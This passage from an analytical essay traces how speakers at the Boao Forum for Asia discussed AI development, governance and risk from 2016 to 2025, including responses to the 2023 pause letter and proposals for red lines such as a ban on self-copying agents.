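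Industry had been part of the discussion all along, but its share grew. In 2016 the Forum held a television debate on smart manufacturing a few hours before the one on AlphaGo. That afternoon, Wang told Liang Dong that machines would first take the jobs of auditors, who work with a closed set of figures, and drivers, who look at a limited scene and have one clear aim, to avoid accidents.

### The national plan of 2017

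Between the 2017 and 2018 conferences, China's cabinet issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan alarmed many Americans, partly because it was misread, according to *Why the US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology*, an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Later in 2017, the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to build national AI platforms. Executives from two of these companies sat on the "Put AI to Work" panel.

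There is reason to doubt that the Forum simply followed the plan, even though the dates fit. Companies had more to sell by 2018 and would have wanted to talk about it anyway. The plan's contents are a stronger reason for doubt. It also covers jobs, privacy and ethics, includes safe and controllable AI among its goals, and sets 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws and ethical rules. Organisers following the plan would therefore have had good reason to hold a session on governance.

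Other conferences in China discussed the risks and governance of AI. In September 2018, the World Economic Forum held a session in Tianjin, developed with Tencent, on how a global framework could promote ethical AI and prevent abuse (*A Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In November 2019, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying discussed the challenge of AI to humanity in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Fu described superintelligence as still far off but supported common rules for safe and responsible AI. She had moderated a panel on maritime security at Boao that March. AI governance was evidently an acceptable subject in China, and at least one suitable speaker already attended Boao, so the subject's absence from the programme looks more like a choice of emphasis than a taboo.

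### The pandemic years

The Forum held no annual conference in 2020 because of Covid-19. It met again in April 2021 and April 2022, but little is on record about AI at the 2022 meeting.

The 2021 conference held an AI session on 19 April, which *Technological progress is key to the future* (Lu, 2021) covered in Beijing Review. The discussion was about education and products. Du Lan of iFlytek wanted AI taught from primary school to university. Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, thought people would understand AI best by using products such as smart speakers.

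Max Yuan was there again and sounded much more cautious than in 2016. Five years earlier, he had told a television audience that AI would become a new species. Now he said that AI had not broken through the technical limits of the past 60 years and that it depended on progress in many basic sciences. He was also concerned that people expected AI to be far more than a tool.

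## 2023 to 2025: governance panels after ChatGPT

### 2023: the pause letter

About 2,000 delegates (Gong, 2023) attended the Boao conference of 28 to 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had just released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Baidu had launched its own chatbot, Ernie Bot.

The panel on the digital economy on 29 March was mostly about business. *ChatGPT-Like AI Drives Productivity&Creativity, Experts Say* (Gao, 2023) reports that Shen Dou of Baidu predicted that more than half of all people would need to do creative work, and that Wang Rui of Intel said her company saw only opportunities. Wang Jiangping, a vice minister of industry, wanted China to be tolerant in the early stages and improve its laws once problems emerged. That approach is sensible for harms that start small, such as fake news reports, but poor for a danger whose first serious case may be irreversible,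 which was Musk's worry in 2015. The internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI only thirteen days after the panel.

The Chinese companies complained mainly about a lack of resources. According to Cheng (2023), in *China's tech firms, govt require more cooperation*, Du Lan of iFlytek wanted the government to help build an "independent and controllable" platform for large models. "Controllable" here means that no foreign supplier can cut China off, but Chinese speakers often use the same word to mean that people can stop a model. Shen asked what smaller companies would do if one day they couldn't buy chips.

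The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, had published an open letter that month asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk and Stuart Russell had signed it. At Boao on 30 March, Du replied that "we are not willing to see a stop or slowdown" of this technology, according to China Daily (2023). She said technology cannot be stopped or reversed once it advances, but she also wanted more work on safe and controllable AI. The economist Justin Yifu Lin told the Forum that people should embrace the change instead of worrying about it. He said there might be fewer jobs, but people would have more chances to enjoy life.

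The letter didn't ask anyone to reverse anything, so Du was answering a bigger demand than it made. It is also odd that Chinese companies objected at all. The same day, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wrote on social media that they were about two years behind GPT-4 and that it was therefore too early to worry about the risks. If he was right, the pause would not have stopped any Chinese project and would have given Chinese companies six months to catch up. Perhaps they feared that a pause abroad would encourage stricter rules at home, just when they were asking the government to help them go faster.

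State media did not have to echo their refusal. Four days later, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an opinion piece in the same newspaper, backed the letter and called a suspension the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. China Daily writes largely for foreigners, so the piece may be weak evidence of debate inside China, but it suggests that support for a pause could be published.

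### 2024: "AIGC Reshaping the World"

In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions. *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (Cheng, 2024) described the comments at a Boao panel on 27 March as an attempt to address the "AI anxiety" about falling behind that Sora had caused in parts of the Chinese industry. Liu Cong, an iFlytek vice president, admitted that "we still have a gap", according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'needs to focus on boosting domestic AI sector'*. He expected iFlytek's model to catch up with GPT-4 in Chinese by the middle of the year. He stressed that the company trained it on an independent computing platform, which iFLYTEK's *Boao Forum for Asia 2024 Annual Conference* (2024) describes as a joint project with Huawei.

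Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also sat on a United Nations (UN) advisory body on AI, tried to calm the industry down. His argument had three parts:

1. AI is a foundational technology, so many countries can find their own opportunities in building infrastructure and applications.
2. A country with a different culture should work out what it wants from the technology instead of copying the leader.
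3. The more pressing question is how the world can unite to make AI safer and more reliable.

"The US will not lead the future AI development alone, nor will China," he said. The first two parts are a fair answer to a company worried about its market. They don't support the third, because two countries can both benefit from applications and still race to build the strongest model.

The South China Morning Post attributes a very different opinion to Zeng, that China's biggest problem in AI is its reluctance to take greater risks. But it describes him as the head of China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group whose chairman has the same name, so the chairman may well have made the remark instead.

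Russell attacked the idea of a race more directly. If people can make AI that is safe and more capable than themselves, he said, it would be a source of unlimited wealth, and there would be no need to compete for it. He called zero-sum thinking a "huge mistake". This argument addresses only the economic motive for a race. A government may care less about how rich it becomes than about whether a rival gets a military advantage first. Russell thought the bigger issue was how to live safely with such a technology, which he said was still an open question.

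Zhang Yaqin, by then dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, was optimistic, according to Xinhua, but had "some concerns about the risks" and wanted governance in place while the industry develops. He distinguished two kinds of human wisdom, one for inventing technologies and one for guiding them.

He had been much more specific in Beijing three days earlier. A summary by the China Development Research Foundation of a session at the China Development Forum lists three risks that he expected within five years. One was false information. Another was that models' habit of making things up would do more damage once they ran machines or worked with living tissue. The last came from connecting models to the financial system, the armed forces and the power grid. He also made five proposals:

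- label digital humans and other AI agents, much as publishers label advertisements
- register every robot to a person or company, so that someone is responsible when it does harm
- regulate models by level, depending on whether they work in the physical world, in biology or elsewhere
- spend more on research into the risks
- agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may let an AI do

He based the red lines on a consensus that Chinese and foreign scientists had reached in Beijing that month. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Zhang and Russell had founded with two other scientists in October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The Boao panel therefore included two founders of a leading dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risk. Zhang may have repeated some of his proposals on the panel, but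 the press reports don't show whether he did.

Another panelist, Kyoung Mu Lee of Seoul National University, thought it was "almost time to enter the era of artificial general intelligence", as NetEase's *AI applications, challenges highlighted at 2024 Boao Forum* (2024) reports, while Russell still saw substantial gaps. Frank Meng of Qualcomm China, also on the panel, told reporters he wasn't anxious about AI replacing people but worried more that those who master AI would take advantage of everyone else, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2024). Liu wanted limits and controls throughout development because general AI could create social risks and ethical problems.

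### 2024: "Global AI Governance"

The next day the Forum held a panel under the title missing from its 2019 agenda. Tian Wei of CGTN moderated, as she had in 2017. CGTN's *Live* (2024) lists seven speakers, including a Chinese diplomat, the dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, and the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

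*Cooperation urged for AI governance* (Xu, 2024) reports the speakers' positions. Mathias Cormann of the OECD wanted countries to benefit from AI in a way that is "safe, responsible, ethical", and said his organisation was updating its 2019 standard. He was most concrete about the danger of disruption to the labour market. Lee said that rules for products aren't enough, because people can use a harmless product maliciously. Lu Jinghui, chief security officer of the phone maker Vivo, said that governance should keep innovation in the users' interest.

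Christopher Thomas of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said computing power is so expensive that a small group controls it, and he wanted every country to be able to build its own computing clusters. He also complained that if America and China each did everything separately, they would "waste our money on duplication". These two aims are in tension, since nearly 200 national clusters would duplicate a great deal. Shared clusters, or clusters built to common standards, might satisfy both.

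Dong Zhihua, a counsellor at the Chinese foreign ministry, gave the official position. She wanted the UN to play the central role and all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules. She opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. The second objection was evidently to the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

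Almost none of this was new. Dong's sentences about equal rules, exclusive groups and coercive measures repeat nearly word for word the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023. She added "small yard, high fence", the phrase American officials use for tight controls on a few technologies. She also announced a draft UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July, according to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2024).

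The Initiative also asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times and calls for testing systems according to their level of risk. Neither point appears in the reports of Dong's remarks. China Daily may have cut them, but equal access is also the part on which China has most to gain from an audience full of delegates from developing countries. At this panel, "governance" was largely about who gets to have AI. Equal access and safety limits needn't conflict, because a limit on dangerous systems can apply equally to every country. But a country that is behind in AI will still suspect that any such limit is meant to keep it behind.

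Guests outside the panel spoke more directly about control. Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, said that nobody wants AI to dominate and replace human decisions, according to Newsgd's *Danilo Turk* (2024). Two weeks after the European Parliament passed its AI Act, Michele Geraci, a former Italian vice minister, told Yicai Global that it is hard to write a law for a technology when nobody can predict its next five years.

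### 2025: did the tone turn to risk?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It rivalled leading American models on several tests at a fraction of the cost. Two months later AI was one of the four themes of the Boao conference. Beijing Review's *Boao Forum discusses how countries and enterprises should approach AI* (2025) described "a major change in tone" since 2024, from enthusiasm about the opportunities to a more solemn focus on the risks.

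The programme for 26 March included a panel called "AI: How to Strike a Balance between Application and Governance", and CGTN's *Former Finnish prime minister praises development of AI, calls for global rules* (2025) put that balance at the top of the day's agenda. Zhang Yaqin was on the panel, and this time the press reported the risks he named, that people might be unable to control AI and that bad actors might use it. Huanqiu's *博鳌关键词之"AI治理"* (2025) ("AI governance, a Boao keyword") adds that he was thinking of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. He wanted red lines, such as a ban on agents that copy themselves, because nobody can control the path an agent takes.

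An agent that has spread to many computers is hard to shut down, but the ban needs careful wording. Companies run many copies of the same model every day, and an agent may properly start a second agent to share the work. Zhang presumably wanted to forbid copying that no person has authorised.

Other speakers named other risks. The table includes what they told reporters at the conference, and also draws on the state-run newspaper Global Times (2025), Cheng's *AI advances not domain of single player* (2025), and Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*. Ji gives no year but reports that Jiang Xiaojuan, a former senior cabinet official, spoke on Tuesday 25 March, which fits the 2025 conference.

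| Risk | Who named it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Zhang Yaqin | Global Times, Huanqiu |
| Deliberate misuse | Zhang Yaqin | Global Times |
| Safeguards and rules that lag behind | Zeng Yi; Jiang Xiaojuan; YS Chi of the information company RELX | Global Times, Beijing Review |
| Inequality and the digital divide | Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; Guy Ryder of the UN; Amakobe Sande of UNICEF; Ian Goldin of Oxford | Beijing Review, Global Times |
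| Lost jobs | Ian Goldin; Jiang Xiaojuan | Beijing Review, Ji |
| Sanctions that split or slow the technology | Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen; Carl Fey of BI Norwegian Business School | Cheng |

Inequality has the most names beside it, and three of the four are foreigners or UN officials. Only Zhang clearly named loss of control.

Guo said AI lets unskilled people do things they couldn't before, but rich and well-educated countries can use it best, so it may widen the gap between countries. He called this challenge perhaps more urgent than global warming, saying that warming "may take decades, but the next AI leap may arrive at any moment". Gates made a similar point about timing in 2015, but it applies better to superintelligence than to inequality. A model can appear overnight, but the gap between countries that can use it and countries that can't will open over years,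 as schools and companies adapt or fail to. Global warming is also hard to undo, which is a reason to act quickly even if the warming is slow.

Chi identified the central governance problem when he said there was no "globally accepted mechanism" for limiting how far AI may develop. The European Union's law applied only to its own market, and the UN's resolutions on AI were not binding. He proposed giving up the winner-take-all mindset and creating an ecosystem in which every player wins. But a limit on AI development would require some players to stop when they could continue, and not all of them would consider that a win.

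Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland, offered a more practical model: the shared standards of early mobile telephony. Phone makers had a strong reason to agree on standards because a phone that can't connect to other networks is nearly useless. But an AI company can ignore a safety standard and still have a working product, perhaps sooner, so the standard would need some kind of enforcement.

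Zeng offered a reason why companies might comply anyway. He said new research had found that making a large model safer has almost no effect on its ability to solve problems. Alluding to Mencius's choice between fish and bear's paw, he said that with AI "you can have both" safety and capability. This is encouraging for safety measures such as having a model refuse to help a poisoner, but it doesn't cover measures that limit what an AI may do. Under Zhang's red line, for example, an agent would sometimes be less useful because it may not copy itself.

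Much of the conference was upbeat. In *Boao Forum 2025*, a CGTN column, Mammadov (2025) noted the particular attention to business, such as how companies could build "core competitiveness" in AI. Beijing Review devotes long passages to Vivo's software for blind users and to Chinese technology projects in Egypt, Peru and Chile. Zheng predicted that within 10 to 15 years the United States might depend on Chinese inventions in some sectors. Jiang said that DeepSeek was breaking monopolies and that market forces would resolve the challenges of turning know-how into industry.

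In Ji's report, however, Jiang says the use of AI can't be left entirely to market forces, and she wants careful scrutiny of AI that merely replaces workers. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, also called for clear red lines for AI applications.

The 2024 conference also had a governance panel, and Zhang, Zeng and Lu Jinghui spoke about AI in both years, so I think Beijing Review's claim is half right. The warnings became more specific, but the Chinese speakers' feelings about the competition changed most. They went from consoling people in the industry who were frightened by Sora in 2024 to celebrating DeepSeek in 2025.

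### The same people in other rooms

Zhang Yaqin's list of proposals at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024 is one sign that Boao, or at least the reporting of it, doesn't fully convey what Chinese experts think. On the same afternoon, Zhang Hongjiang, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, spoke enthusiastically about how large models could give robots a brain, according to the China Development Research Foundation. A robot asked to pick an extinct animal from a pile of toys could now work out that it should take the dinosaur. But the session was about governance, and Xue explained that regulation is hard because officials don't know what the technology can do, companies don't know what officials worry about, and sometimes neither side knows the same thing.

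The contrast is sharper for Zeng. According to press reports from Boao in 2025, he wanted safeguards built alongside development. On 30 April 2026, he and Xue joined a discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI, apparently by video. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether AI poses a substantial threat to the human race, and Zeng agreed that it does. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do so. He supported stopping it.

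His opinions may have hardened as AI improved, but that can't be the whole explanation, because he reminded Sanders that he had told the UN Security Council three years earlier that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons. Much of the difference probably came from the questions he was asked. Sanders asked about extinction, while the Boao panel asked how to balance application and governance.

Xue was more restrained in both places. In the transcript published by his Institute for AI International Governance (2026), he called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed rivalry between countries, the technology's rapid development and uncertainty about its risks. He wanted the United States and China to work together on safety standards and emergency protocols.

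China's leaders have since gone beyond what their diplomat reportedly said at Boao in 2024. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi mentioned "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She doubts he means what Western safety researchers mean by it, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for independence from foreign technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks officials gave the safety of the underlying models low priority while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. In 2023 Zhou Hongyi had also given the lag as a reason not to worry.
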